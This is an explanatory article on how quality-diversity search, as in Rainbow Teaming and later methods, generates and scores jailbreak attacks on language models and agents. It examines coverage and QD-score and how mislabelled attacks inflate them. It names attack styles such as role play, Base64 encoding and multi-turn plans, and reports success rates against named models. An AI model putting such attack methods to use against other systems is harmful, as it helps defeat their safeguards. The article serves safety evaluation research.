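# Quality-diversity scores and archive coverage in evolutionary red-teaming

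## How does quality-diversity search fill a grid with attacks, and what do its scores count?

Red-teaming a language model means attacking it to find the inputs that make it respond harmfully before malicious users find them. People first wrote the attacks by hand, but this is slow and one person has a limited number of ideas, so researchers now often use a second language model, which can write thousands of attacks. The model under attack is called the target. Another model, the harm judge, scores how unsafe each of the target's responses is.

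*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to maximise such a score. The target receives a prompt x and returns a response y with probability p(y | x), and the harm judge gives the pair a toxicity score r(x, y). Reinforcement learning then rewards the attacking model for prompts with a high expected r, while a penalty term keeps its text close to what it wrote before training.

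This training raises success rates but makes the prompts very alike. Suppose the attacker has found a role-play prompt that scores 0.95. Every paraphrase of it also scores about 0.95. A new idea that scores 0.4 at first lowers the average, so training steers away from it, although a few revisions might have raised it to 0.95 as well. The formula doesn't reward having two kinds of attack instead of one, even though a thousand versions of one role-play prompt show a developer only one flaw to repair in the target. Wang and colleagues compare this with merely prompting an untrained language model for attacks, which produces more varied attacks that succeed less often.

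Researchers in evolutionary computation, which searches for designs by mutating and selecting them, had the same trouble with robots. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe an earlier experiment with simulated soft robots. Most of the robots within a run looked similar, and the published pictures showed variety because they combined separate runs. Whatever settings the experimenters tried, the robots also rarely used one of the four building materials, a stiff one analogous to bone. Adding a bonus for bone to the scoring formula might have produced robots with too much of it. The experimenters wanted the fastest robot at every level of bone. Searching for the best solution of each type in this way is called quality-diversity search, and Rainbow Teaming builds directly on MAP-Elites, the algorithm that Mouret and Clune proposed for it.

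### The MAP-Elites loop

The user of MAP-Elites supplies a performance measure f(x), for example the speed of robot x, and a feature function b(x), for example the robot's height and weight. These features are the descriptor. Cutting each one into intervals gives a grid in which every cell stands for a combination, such as tall and light. The grid together with the solutions stored in it is the archive, and the best solution found so far for a cell is that cell's elite. The algorithm then does this:

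1. Generate a batch of random solutions, measure the features and performance of each, and put each into its cell. Where several land in one cell, keep the best.
2. Pick a stored solution at random and make a changed copy of it, by random mutation or by crossing it with another.
3. Measure the features and the performance of the copy.
4. If the copy's cell is empty, or its occupant performs worse, store the copy there and discard the occupant. Otherwise discard the copy.
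5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A newcomer competes only with the occupant of its own cell. Mouret and Clune take the reasoning from earlier work by Lehman and Stanley: a race between bears and butterflies is no help to anyone who wants the fastest butterfly. A slow, heavy robot keeps its place for as long as no faster heavy robot turns up, and all that time it stays available as a parent. In a test with small neural networks, Mouret and Clune found that the parent of an elite usually sat nearby in the grid, but that whole lines of descent wandered across large parts of it. They conclude that searching all cells at once helps the search in each one. (They also called their data preliminary and planned to redo every experiment, so the general idea deserves more weight than the particular numbers.)

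The order of steps 2 to 4 matters for what follows. MAP-Elites can assign a solution to a cell only after building and measuring it. Many blueprints produce robots of the same height and weight, and nobody knows beforehand which cell a blueprint will land in. Mouret and Clune note that anyone who could step directly from cell to cell wouldn't need the algorithm and could search the cells exhaustively.

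A cell may stay empty because no solution has that combination of features, as when physics rules out a robot of a certain height and weight, or because a solution exists and the search missed it. The archive looks the same in both cases.

### From robots to prompts

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) filled a grid with attack prompts instead of the robots Mouret and Clune had used. Their safety tests used two descriptors with ten values each, so the grid had 100 cells.

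| Descriptor | Values |
|---|---|
| Risk category | Criminal planning; cybercrime and hacking; fraud and scams; guns and illegal weapons; incitement to discrimination or help with it; regulated or controlled substances; self-harm; sexual content; terrorism; violence and hate |
| Attack style | Authority manipulation; emotional manipulation; historical scenario; hypotheticals; misspellings; role play; slang; technical terms; uncommon dialects; word play |

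A language model starts the archive by writing prompts for the risk categories from scratch and then reworking them for attack style. Each pass of the search loop begins with two separate draws. One picks a parent uniformly at random from the attacks already in the archive. The other picks the destination cell for the next attack, and is more likely to choose cells where the current attack is weak.

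The probability that the search targets a cell next depends on the quality F of the attack in that cell and on a temperature t, which Samvelyan and colleagues set to 0.1. Quality, also called fitness, is here the probability that the response is unsafe according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The pseudocode gives each cell a weight proportional to e^(F/t), which would favour the strongest cells. According to the text and the comment beside the formula, the search should favour the weakest cells, so the formula evidently lacks a minus sign. With the sign restored, a cell with quality 0.1 is e^8, or about 3,000, times as likely to be chosen as a cell with quality 0.9, so nearly all of the effort goes to cells with weak attacks.

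The mutator, the model that rewrites attacks, changes the parent once for each descriptor, first towards the destination cell's risk category and then towards its attack style. In Samvelyan and colleagues' example, the parent is a criminal planning prompt that uses role play, and the destination is the cell for fraud prompts that use misspellings. The new prompt gets the label the mutator was told to produce, rather than one assigned by a classifier. Rainbow Teaming therefore reverses the order of MAP-Elites by choosing the cell before generating the attack.

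The method then checks whether the new prompt copies too much from its parent. It measures their overlap with BLEU, which scores shared word sequences, and drops the new prompt if the score reaches 0.6. About 24% of the rewritten prompts fail this check. The method sends the rest to the target, which responds.

If the destination cell is empty, the new prompt is added regardless of the target's response. If the cell already has an elite, a comparison judge is given the target's responses to the new prompt and the elite, but not the prompts themselves, and picks the more harmful response. The comparison is repeated several times with the order of the responses swapped, because language models tend to favour a position. If the new prompt wins the majority of comparisons, it replaces the elite. The mutator and comparison judge were both instruction-tuned Llama 2 70B models.

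Samvelyan and colleagues give two reasons for comparing responses instead of relying on Llama Guard's probability. Language models agree with people more often when they compare two responses than when they grade one. Also, a score with a maximum can reach it, and then it no longer separates a good attack from a better one. So Llama Guard's probability influences which cell a new attack targets, and the comparison judge alone determines which attacks stay in the archive.

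A run lasts 2,000 iterations, each of which handles a batch of prompts. The batch size is 32 according to the list of settings for the safety experiments, and 16 for most experiments according to the cost analysis, so a run produces between 32,000 and 64,000 candidates for 100 places. Each iteration takes two batched calls to the mutator, one to the target and four to the comparison judge, for a total of 14,000 calls per run.

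Samvelyan and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of their method against Llama 2-chat 7B. One wrote every prompt from scratch without using the archive, and the other kept each mutation inside its parent's cell. The full method had a higher success rate than both, which supports the idea, taken from MAP-Elites, that an attack from one cell can be a useful starting point for an attack in another.

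### Counting cells and adding up quality

At the end of a run there is a grid with attacks in it and a number attached to each. Write N for the number of cells in the grid, K for the number that hold an attack, and f(c) for the quality of the elite in cell c, a number between 0 and 1. Then:

coverage = K / N

Coverage counts every cell that holds an attack, even if the target refused it outright, but papers divide that count by different totals. Rainbow Teaming divides by all the cells in the archive. Mouret and Clune wanted to divide by the number of cells that any solution could fill. Nobody knows that number, so they used the number filled by at least one run of any algorithm in their comparison. If a run fills 60 cells of a 100-cell grid and all runs together fill 80, its coverage is 60% by Rainbow Teaming's definition and 75% by Mouret and Clune's. The second figure would fall if a new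 algorithm in the comparison filled cells that no earlier run had.

The successful-cell share is stricter:

successful-cell share = (number of cells whose elite made the target fail) / N

Researchers have to define what "made the target fail" means. They can use a yes-or-no verdict from a harm judge or a threshold on quality, such as f(c) ≥ 0.5.

The attack success rate has the same numerator in mind but leaves the denominator open:

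attack success rate = (successful attacks in a set) / (all attacks in that set)

An attack success rate depends on the set it is computed over. Samvelyan and colleagues usually use the prompts in the final archive, and they report a rate of about 92% against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, with GPT-4 as the harm judge. In another experiment, they aimed 1,000 prompts at JailbreakBench, a public list of 100 specific harmful behaviours, with 10 for each behaviour. They counted a prompt as successful if any of four responses was harmful. Llama Guard found 66 successful prompts, which elicited 41 different behaviours, so the same experiment had a success rate of 6.6% by prompt and 41% by behaviour.

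When the set consists of the elites in an archive, the rates fit together:

successful-cell share = coverage × attack success rate over the elites

When the archive is full, coverage is 1 and the two success figures are equal. The 92% comes from a full archive, in which all 100 cells held a prompt. The figures can differ widely when the archive is partly empty. For example, the attack success rate over the elites can be 100% even if only one cell is filled.

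All these figures count an attack or leave it out. The QD-score adds up how good the attacks are:

QD-score = sum of f(c) over all filled cells

The quality-diversity score goes back to work by Pugh, Soros and Stanley. In *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and colleagues (2015) compared several quality-diversity algorithms and showed that their performance depends on how closely the measure of quality is aligned with the descriptor. If the descriptor is how far a robot gets and quality is its speed, selecting for speed is enough to fill the far cells. In *Quality Diversity*, Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) presented the area as a new frontier for evolutionary computation. They argued from natural evolution, which improves creatures within each niche while producing new niches. Comparing algorithms that try to do both requires a measure that responds to both.

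*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) calls the QD-score the field's traditional performance measure and cites the 2016 article for it. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) gives the same sum and explains that it rises when more cells are filled and when the solutions in filled cells improve. Filling a cell can lower the sum if quality is negative, but probabilities avoid this problem because they are never negative. Wang and colleagues brought the QD-score to red-teaming, reporting it alongside coverage as a main result. Rainbow Teaming does not report a QD-score.

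The sum splits neatly into parts. The mean quality of the filled cells is the QD-score divided by K, so the QD-score equals K times that mean. Coverage is K / N, so K equals N times coverage. Put one into the other:

QD-score = N × coverage × mean quality of filled cells

The QD-score grows with the size of the grid, so a value of 60 means little without knowing whether the grid has 64 cells or 10,000. For a given grid, the score is a product, so a gain in one factor can hide a loss in the other.

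This identity can be used to calculate a score that Samvelyan and colleagues did not report. Besides safety, they tested trivia questions that the target gets wrong, using a grid of topic, question word and question length, and reported a coverage of 0.97 and a mean fitness of 0.91. If that mean covers only the filled cells, the QD-score per cell is 0.97 × 0.91, or about 0.88. The full QD-score is uncertain because the paper implies two different archive sizes. Ten topics, four question words and ten lengths make 400 cells, which gives a score of about 353, but the list of settings for the same experiment has an archive size of 100, which gives about 88.

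The share of cells that hold a successful question can also be calculated from the coverage and the mean fitness. In this experiment, a question that works gets a fitness of 1, and one that fails gets 0.1 but can still enter an empty cell. A mean of 0.91 therefore implies that nine in ten of the stored questions worked. About 87% of the cells hold a successful question, 10% hold a failed one that still counts towards coverage, and 3% are empty.

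As long as quality is never negative, the QD-score of a MAP-Elites run can't fall, because the algorithm replaces an elite only with one that has a higher f. Rainbow Teaming replaces an elite when the comparison judge picks the new response over the old one. Llama Guard may well give the new response a lower probability, and then the replacement lowers the QD-score based on Llama Guard even though the archive has improved according to the judge.

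Several variants of the sum are in use. *Convergent Functions, Divergent Forms* (2025), on evolving robot bodies, divides it by the number of cells, 40 in that study, which removes the dependence on grid size. It also rescales quality so that the worst filled cell in the final population gets 0 and the best gets 1. This helps when raw fitness has no natural range, but it means the worst filled cell adds no more to the score than an empty one. Mouret and Clune's global reliability divides the quality in each cell by the best quality that any run has found for that cell, then averages over all cells that any run has filled. If no run has ever exceeded 0.2 in a cell because the target is robust there, a run that reaches 0.2 scores 1 for that cell in the reliability average but adds only 0.2 to its QD-score.

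Mouret and Clune use "precision" for the same calculation restricted to cells that the run filled. In their robot experiment, MAP-Elites scored well above ordinary evolutionary algorithms on coverage and reliability, but significantly below them on precision. The ordinary algorithms had spent all their evaluations on very few cells and did well in those. The ranking therefore depended on whether a method was penalized for cells it never reached.

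### The archive profile

The successful-cell share needs a threshold, and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. One way out is to use all of them. *Don't Bet on Luck Alone* (2023) reports an archive profile, a curve that gives for each quality threshold the number or proportion of cells whose elite lies above it:

profile(t) = (number of cells with f(c) > t) / N

The robots in that work perform differently from one trial to the next, so it retests each stored solution several times and averages the results before drawing the curve. The sum of these averages is the corrected QD-score. Without the retests, a solution stored because of one lucky trial would keep its inflated score. The same inflation can occur when a language model responds differently each time it gets the same prompt.

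The profile contains the other scores. Its height at threshold 0 is the coverage, provided that every stored attack has a quality above zero. Its height at 0.5 is the successful-cell share for that threshold, apart from elites at exactly 0.5. The area under the profile is the QD-score divided by N. For example, an elite with quality 0.8 counts only at thresholds from 0 up to 0.8, so it adds a strip of length 0.8 and height 1/N. The strips of all elites add up to the sum of their qualities divided by N. A QD-score alone therefore gives the area under the profile but not its shape.

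### Three archives with one score

A three-by-three grid can show how much the distribution of scores across cells matters. Archive A has six attacks, three good and three poor. Archive B has three perfect attacks. Archive C has a weak attack in each of the nine cells. The threshold for success is 0.5.

| | Archive A | Archive B | Archive C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the elites | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | one third in every cell |
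| QD-score | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Coverage | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Mean quality of filled cells | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Successful-cell share | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Attack success rate over the elites | 50% | 100% | 0% |

The identity holds in each column because 9 × 6/9 × 0.5 for A, 9 × 3/9 × 1.0 for B and 9 × 9/9 × 1/3 for C all equal 3.0.

A and B also have three successes each, so someone who reported only the QD-score and the successful-cell share would call them equal. But A has twice the coverage, and B has twice the attack success rate. Their profiles differ too. Above thresholds of 0.05, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.95, archive A has 6, 4, 3, 2 and 0 cells, while B has 3 every time. The area under the two curves is the same.

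Whether A or B is better depends on what the results are for. For someone who wants working attacks to train a target against, B is at least as good, because its three attacks succeed with about as much certainty as the classifier can give. A is slightly more useful for someone who wants to know where the target is weak, because it also shows that the target withstood an attack in each of three more cells. The advantage is small because Rainbow Teaming's rule lets an attack enter an empty cell however low its score, so an elite scoring 0.1 may be the only attack tried there.

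C has perfect coverage and the same QD-score as the other two, even though all its attacks failed. On a grid of 100 cells, the size used in Rainbow Teaming, a QD-score of 45 can come from 100 attacks that each score 0.45, all of them failures at a threshold of 0.5, or from 90 attacks that each score exactly 0.5, all of them successes. A QD-score of 88 requires at least 77 successes, because 76 perfect attacks and 24 near misses would total just under 88. A very high QD-score therefore implies many successes, as the classifier counts them, but little can be inferred about their number from a middling one.

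### What the scores were made for

In robotics, a full archive is useful in itself. Mouret and Clune mention a damaged robot that searches its archive for a new way to walk. More filled cells give the robot more alternatives, and higher quality means better ways to walk, so a score that combines the two is a fair summary of what the robot's owner has gained. A red-teaming archive, by contrast, collects another system's failures. A high QD-score is good for the inventor of an attack method but bad for the developer of the target. The score depends on both how good the search was and how weak the target is.

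The older work also uses much finer grids. Mouret and Clune used 512 × 512 cells for their neural networks and 128 × 128 for their simulated robots, and *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* uses 10,000 cells for two of its benchmarks and 40,000 for a third. On grids this fine, a single cell barely changes coverage, so coverage behaves like a continuous quantity. In a 10 × 10 archive, each cell is one percentage point of coverage and has a name that readers will take seriously, such as terrorism by role play.

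The two uses differ most in how a solution gets its place in the grid. A robot's descriptors can be measured or computed. For the simulated soft robots, they were the percentage of the available space that the body filled and the percentage of bone. For a real robot arm, a camera followed a red dot at its tip, and the dot's horizontal position determined which of 64 cells the solution went into. *Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (2023) gives as typical examples the agent's final position and the proportion of time that a robot's feet touch the ground. Cameras and simulators make errors too, but the dot had a definite position, and a second camera would settle most disputes about it.

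MADRID, the forerunner of Rainbow Teaming, still had descriptors of this sort. Samvelyan (2024) describes it in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* as a method that looks for situations in a football video game where a trained player does much worse than a reference player would. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the coordinates of the ball, which anyone can read off. For Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues kept the archive and the search but replaced the coordinates with categories such as emotional manipulation and authority manipulation, which they note are not mutually exclusive.

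## What puts an attack in a cell, and when does the cell count as filled?

A prompt has no inherent coordinates, so a model or program has to assign it to a category such as emotional manipulation or authority manipulation. Some methods prescribe the label by instructing the mutator to produce an attack in a given category and filing the result there. Others measure it by having a judge read the finished attack and pick a category. A method can also build attacks from labelled components, in which case each attack inherits its components' labels.

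The way a method labels attacks can decide which cell an attack goes in. Suppose a method asks the mutator to turn a role-play prompt into a fraud prompt that uses misspellings. The mutator adds the misspellings but leaves the role play in, and the target responds with advice on hacking. The attack goes under fraud and misspellings if labels are prescribed, but may well go under cybercrime and role play if they are measured. Inherited labels would need a list of components, which doesn't exist for text that a language model has rewritten freely.

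### Prescribed labels

Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for choosing the cell before the mutator writes the attack. It removes the need for a classifier that sorts attacks into cells, which they say "can be inaccurate". It makes the mutator attempt categories that it would otherwise rarely produce. It also keeps the search from using attempts on cells that already hold strong attacks.

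The last two reasons are convincing, but the first is incomplete. Removing the classifier removes its errors, but the mutator also makes errors, and now nothing catches them. No step checks whether the attack still fits its new risk category after the mutator changes the attack style.

Three models later check the target's responses, each by a different criterion. The comparison judge receives only the two responses, without the cell's risk category or style. GPT-4, which supplied the success rate of about 92%, labels a response unsafe if it is harmful on any of the ten risk topics, so a response that explains how to build a weapon would count as a success in a fraud cell. Llama Guard is stricter and counts an attack as successful only if the response violates the risk category of the attack's cell. None of the three checks the attack's style, so if the mutator left out the misspellings and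 the target still gave a harmful response, the misspellings cell would hold a success.

Llama Guard nevertheless labels more attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B successful than GPT-4 does, 95% against 92%. The gap widens when the target runs with an older system prompt that stresses safety, with rates of 74% and 51%. GPT-4 evidently labels fewer responses unsafe, so the difference between the two rates doesn't show how many responses fell into another category.

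The 95% is still decent evidence for the risk labels. If Llama Guard is right, nearly all the responses violated the category they were filed under. They may have violated other categories too, which Llama Guard would not show because it checks one category at a time. A plan for a bombing, for example, is both terrorism and violence. Samvelyan and colleagues report no such figure for attack style. In a successful cell named "terrorism by role play", a classifier therefore supports the terrorism label, but the only evidence for the role play label is that the mutator was instructed to use that style.

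### Measured labels

Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT), a method from Wang and colleagues, uses the ten attack styles of Rainbow Teaming and adds an eleventh for straightforward requests. It combines these with the 14 risk categories of Llama Guard 3, a later version of the same classifier, to make 154 cells.

After the target responds, Llama Guard 3 processes the prompt and response and outputs a probability that the response is unsafe, which serves as the quality, and a probability for each risk category. Wang and colleagues knew of no specialised classifier for attack styles, so they used a general language model to classify each prompt's style. This was the small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in their first experiments and GPT-4.1 in the larger ones. The attack then goes into the cell for its most probable risk category and most probable style.

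QDRT also tells the attacking model what to aim for, but this instruction doesn't decide the cell. It enters the reward that the attacking model receives in training. For a requested risk category c and style s, the reward for prompt x is

r(c, s, x) = average over responses y of p(c | x, y) × p(s | x) × r(x, y)

where the first two factors are the judges' probabilities for the requested category and style, and the last is the probability that the response is unsafe. Say the response is unsafe with probability 0.8 and fits the requested risk category with probability 0.9, but the style judge gives the requested style only 0.5. The reward is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36. An attack that misses its assignment earns little, and it goes to the cell where the judges think it belongs.

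This solves the problem of the unreliable mutator, but the archive now depends on the judges' accuracy. Llama Guard 3 supplies both the risk category and the quality score, so one error can put an attack in the wrong cell with the wrong score. The style judge must choose exactly one style, even for a prompt that mixes slang with role play. A style that wins by 0.51 to 0.49 fills the cell just as one that wins by 0.99 to 0.01 does. Wang and colleagues had another language model relabel the styles, which lowered the QD-scores somewhat, but they leave testing the style judges with human feedback to future work.

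They also ran Rainbow Teaming and sorted its attacks with their own judges. The attacks covered between 40% and 66% of the cells, depending on the target, although a method with prescribed labels can assign an attack to any cell. The grid and seed prompts differed from those of the original experiments, so mislabelled attacks may explain only part of the shortfall.

### Inherited labels

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves short lists of components rather than text. Each attack is a list containing a primary strategy such as role play, an optional second strategy, an encoding such as Base64 that disguises the words, and a persona. A program turns the list into a prompt by filling in templates, and a mutation swaps one component for another.

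The grid's three axes are strategy, encoding and prompt length. The program copies the strategy and encoding from the list of components, then measures the finished prompt and assigns its length to one of six bins. Six strategies, six encodings and six length bins give 216 cells.

Copied labels avoid the errors of mutators and classifiers. If the list contains Base64, the program did apply Base64. But the label records how the program built the prompt, and the prompt may not match the label. One of the six strategies is called multi-turn, but the target receives only one message, which Mitra lists as a limitation. An attack that combines two strategies counts only under its primary one, because the grid has no axis for the second. "Encoding" names both a strategy and an axis, so the grid has cells for the encoding strategy without any encoding. The grid has no axis for risk category, because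 every attack carries the same generic request for something harmful.

### Failed attacks in filled cells

Rainbow Teaming lets a refused attack fill an empty cell. The consequences are easy to see in its trivia experiment because fitness there has only two possible values.

Each trivia question goes to the target, Llama 2-chat 7B, and to Llama 2-chat 70B, which acts as an oracle. A question gets a fitness of 1 if a judge model finds that it asks for an objective fact and that the oracle answered it better than the target did. Any other question gets 0.1 and can only enter an empty cell. A fitness of 0.1 can therefore mean that the target answered correctly, that the question was vague or asked for an opinion, or that the judge's verdict was uncertain.

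Samvelyan and colleagues keep these failures as parents for later questions, which is sensible during the search. But the failures left at the end of the run raise the coverage (0.97) and lower the mean fitness (0.91).

The effect is larger for the same experiment's baseline, which wrote every question from scratch. It reached a coverage of 0.90 and a mean fitness of 0.79. If the mean covers only filled cells, about 77% of its stored questions worked, so 69% of all cells held a successful question, compared with about 87% for Rainbow Teaming. The baseline was thus 7 percentage points behind on coverage but about 18 points behind on successful cells.

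QDRT has no minimum score for entry either. It assigns even a refused attack to the cell for its most probable risk category and style, and adds the attack if that cell has room. Before any training, Wang and colleagues scored their starting benchmark prompts against Gemma-2-9B and found a coverage of 12% and a QD-score of 2.2. That is about 18 of the 154 cells, with a mean quality of about 0.12. At most four of those cells can have held an attack with a quality of 0.5 or more, because five would add up to at least 2.5.

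After training, QDRT covered 98% of the cells against both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, but the attacks on Qwen2.5-7B were much more likely to have worked, according to Llama Guard 3's scores. The QD-score was 93.9 for Gemma-2-9B and 130.2 for Qwen2.5-7B, or a mean quality of about 0.62 and 0.86. Wang and colleagues set no threshold for success, but they publish archive profiles, which cover every threshold.

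### Mitra's 36 cells

Mitra attacked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Devstral-small-2, a small coding model without dedicated safety training. The search kept a population of 30 attacks for 20 generations against Devstral and 30 generations against each of the others, or about 900 attacks for each of those three. The harm judge is a simple program that looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". It gives 1.0 for compliance, 0.4 for an ambiguous response and 0 for a refusal. Mitra keeps the entry rule of MAP-Elites, so a refused attack can fill an empty cell here too.

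The search filled 36 of the 216 cells, a coverage of 16.7%. Mitra gives this figure "across all models", which could mean that each target's archive had 36 filled cells or that all four together did. Every strategy achieved full compliance against Devstral but peaked at 0.4 against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where no cell held a compliant response. The successful-cell share for Claude was therefore zero, which the coverage figure does not show.

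The QD-score wouldn't have shown this either. If Claude's archive had 36 filled cells with a score of 0.4 each, its QD-score would be 14.4. An archive with 18 attacks scored 0.8 and 18 outright refusals scored 0 would have the same coverage and QD-score, but half of its filled cells would hold successes. Mitra describes Claude's ambiguous responses as acknowledging the scenario and then redirecting without giving restricted content. These sound like polite refusals, but each adds 0.4 to the QD-score.

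The best attacks against GPT-4o-mini and Gemini scored 0.8, and Mitra counts scores of 0.8 and above as successes. But the description of the judge and the pseudocode both allow only scores of 0, 0.4 and 1.0. The list of settings includes 0.8 but doesn't explain what kind of response would receive that score.

Coverage also depends on the length axis. The 36 filled cells could each hold a different pair of strategy and encoding, which would make coverage without the length axis 100%, or they could hold the same few pairs at several lengths. Mitra reports only "10+" distinct pairs per model, so coverage without the length axis could be anywhere from 28% (10 of the 36 possible pairs) to 100%.

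A fixed template around a fixed request gives a prompt of roughly the same length every time, so many combinations of strategy, encoding and length may be hard or impossible to produce. This could explain the low coverage. Mitra found that the archives stopped filling up at around generation 20 and concludes that the budget was large enough. That may be right, but the archives would also stop filling up if the mutations couldn't reach the remaining cells.

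Mitra also reports that hypothetical framing accounts for 31% of the filled cells and authority appeals for 9%, and takes this as a sign that reframing a request has more potential than impersonating someone. But failed attacks also fill cells, so the percentages mostly reflect how many encodings and lengths the search tried with each strategy. Counting only the cells with successful attacks would support the conclusion better.

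### Other rules for entry

*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) sets a minimum score for entry. It prescribes the cell as Rainbow Teaming does, but a small classifier, Llama-Guard-3-1B, scores each response separately, and an attack enters only if the probability of an unsafe response is above 0.6. All attacks that pass are kept, so a cell can hold many. Against Ministral-8B, the archives held about 10,400 prompts on average, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming.

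A candidate that the target plainly refused shouldn't pass this check, which brings coverage much closer to the successful-cell share. But the archive starts with 100 prompts from benchmark datasets, and a cell that holds only one of these is evidence of a score above 0.6 only if the starting prompts had to pass the same check. Also, a larger classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, makes the final classification, which sometimes differs from the check's result. When Dang and colleagues took only the highest-scoring prompt from each cell, the success rate under the larger classifier was about 96% for one combination of target and dataset and 89% for another.

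At the other extreme, *T-MAP* (2026) fills every cell before its search begins, so coverage starts at 100% and can't change. It attacks agents, which are language models that can use tools to send emails or run code. Its grid has eight risk categories and eight attack styles, and a language model writes one initial attack for each of the 64 cells. The method stores all of these attacks, whatever the agent does in response.

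A judge model grades each attack on four levels: the agent refused (0), its tool calls failed (1), it completed part of the harmful action (2), or it completed all of it (3). Only level 3 counts as a realized attack. One baseline stops after writing a single prompt per cell. In the code-execution environment, the agent, which ran on GPT-5-mini, refused all 64 of these prompts, so the archive was full without a single successful attack. After the full search, 36 of the 64 cells held a realized attack and 9 still held a refused one. The judge sees the cell's risk category and style, but its grading rules concern only how far the agent got with the harmful action, so an attack with the wrong style can still reach level 3.

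*EvoFlint* (Qiao, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) stores plans for conversations of up to ten turns. Its archive has six cells, one for each risk category, and each cell holds up to 15 plans. A language model invents some plans for a category and derives others from plans already in the archive. Apparently no classifier checks afterwards that a plan belongs in its category.

Plans within a cell compete on two scores. The first is novelty, the average distance between the embedding of a plan's description and those of the most similar plans. The second is the plan's rank among those same plans by success rate and by the severity of the worst response it obtained. A new plan enters the cell unless an existing plan dominates it, meaning the existing plan is at least as good on both scores and better on one, so an unusual plan can enter without ever having worked. Because novelty is computed from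 descriptions, two plans with different descriptions count as different even if they lead to similar conversations.

For the final results, Qiao and colleagues used requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful behaviours. They counted a request as a success only if GPT-4o gave a response the top score on a five-point scale. When GPT-4o was also the target, the archive held 39 plans, with at least four in every cell, so coverage was 100%. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the plans for chemical and biological harm had a success rate of 0%.

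The six methods therefore mean quite different things by a filled cell:

| Method | Source of the label | What can fill an empty cell | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and colleagues | Prescribed | Any candidate that differs enough from its parent | GPT-4 finds the response unsafe on any topic, or Llama Guard finds that it violates the cell's risk category |
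| QDRT, Wang and colleagues | Measured by Llama Guard 3 (risk) and a general language model (style) | Any attack | No threshold |
| Mitra | Inherited (strategy, encoding) and measured (length) | Any attack | A score of at least 0.8 from the refusal-phrase program |
| RainbowPlus, Dang and colleagues | Prescribed | A candidate that Llama-Guard-3-1B scores above 0.6; the archive starts with 100 benchmark prompts | Llama-Guard-3-8B finds the response unsafe |
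| *T-MAP* | Prescribed | One starting attack per cell, whatever its outcome | Level 3: the agent completed the harmful action |
| EvoFlint, Qiao and colleagues | Apparently prescribed (risk category only) | Any plan; later ones need novelty or a good rank among similar plans | GPT-4o gives the response the top score |

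## How do wrong category labels change coverage and the QD-score?

Coverage rises when an attack lands in an empty cell, and it never falls. If the style judge mislabels a role-play prompt as slang while the slang cell is empty, that cell then counts as filled. The mislabelled prompt stays there until an attack with a higher score replaces it. Neither that replacement nor correct labels on other role-play prompts will empty the cell.

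The opposite mistake, missing a prompt's true category, does less harm. If the judge files a genuine slang prompt under role play, a later slang prompt can still fill the empty slang cell. The cell stays empty for good only if the judge almost never recognises slang. As the search tries more attacks, false entries therefore accumulate, while later prompts fill most of the cells wrongly left empty.

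### A row with one real style

Take one row of Rainbow Teaming's grid, for example fraud, with its ten attack styles. Suppose every attack in the row uses role play, so the true coverage of the row is 10%. The style judge labels 95% of the attacks correctly and spreads the other 5% evenly over the nine other styles. Each attack then has a probability of 0.05/9, or about 0.0056, of landing in the slang cell. After n attacks,

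P(slang cell filled) = 1 − (1 − 0.05/9)^n

For 200 attacks, this probability is about 0.67 for each of the nine other cells, so on average six of them hold a mislabelled attack. Including the role-play cell, an average of seven of the ten cells are filled.

The QD-score rises too, because a mislabelled attack's full quality counts towards it. The last column of the table assumes that each attack's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

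| Attacks tried | Expected coverage of the row (truth: 10%) | Expected QD-score of the row (truth: about 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 1.4 |
| 50 | 32% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 48% | 3.1 |
| 200 | 70% | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 8.4 |

The judge mislabels only 5% of the attacks, but after 200 attacks about six of the seven elites are in the wrong cell. A developer who tested the judge on a random sample of attacks would find it 95% accurate, but could infer almost nothing from this about the accuracy of the archive.

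A minimum score for entry doesn't solve this, because a role-play attack that works still works when it is mislabeled as slang. If half of the attacks miss the minimum, the row has 100 chances for a labeling mistake instead of 200, and expected coverage falls from 70% to 48%.

Wrong labels can also do damage when every cell already holds a genuine attack. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that walks on all four legs while a faulty sensor records three. It is faster than any robot that really walks on three legs, so it replaces them in their cell and none of them can replace it. The same can happen with prompts. If the best genuine slang attack has a quality of 0.5 against some target, a role-play prompt with a quality of 0.95 that is mislabelled as slang will replace it. Coverage doesn't change, the QD-score goes up by 0.45, and the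 developer now believes that slang works very well against the target.

### What the calculation assumes

The row with one real style is the worst case. If the attacks used five of the ten styles, expected coverage after 200 attacks would be 84%, while true coverage would be 50%. If they used all ten, labeling mistakes couldn't raise coverage.

The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly, but a judge may confuse particular pairs of styles. If the style judge only mistakes role play for hypotheticals, all the wrong labels go to one cell. After 200 attacks, that cell almost certainly holds a mislabelled attack, but the other eight stay empty. Expected coverage is then 20%, which is much closer to the truth. However, the one false cell looks very convincing, because it holds the strongest of about ten mislabelled attacks.

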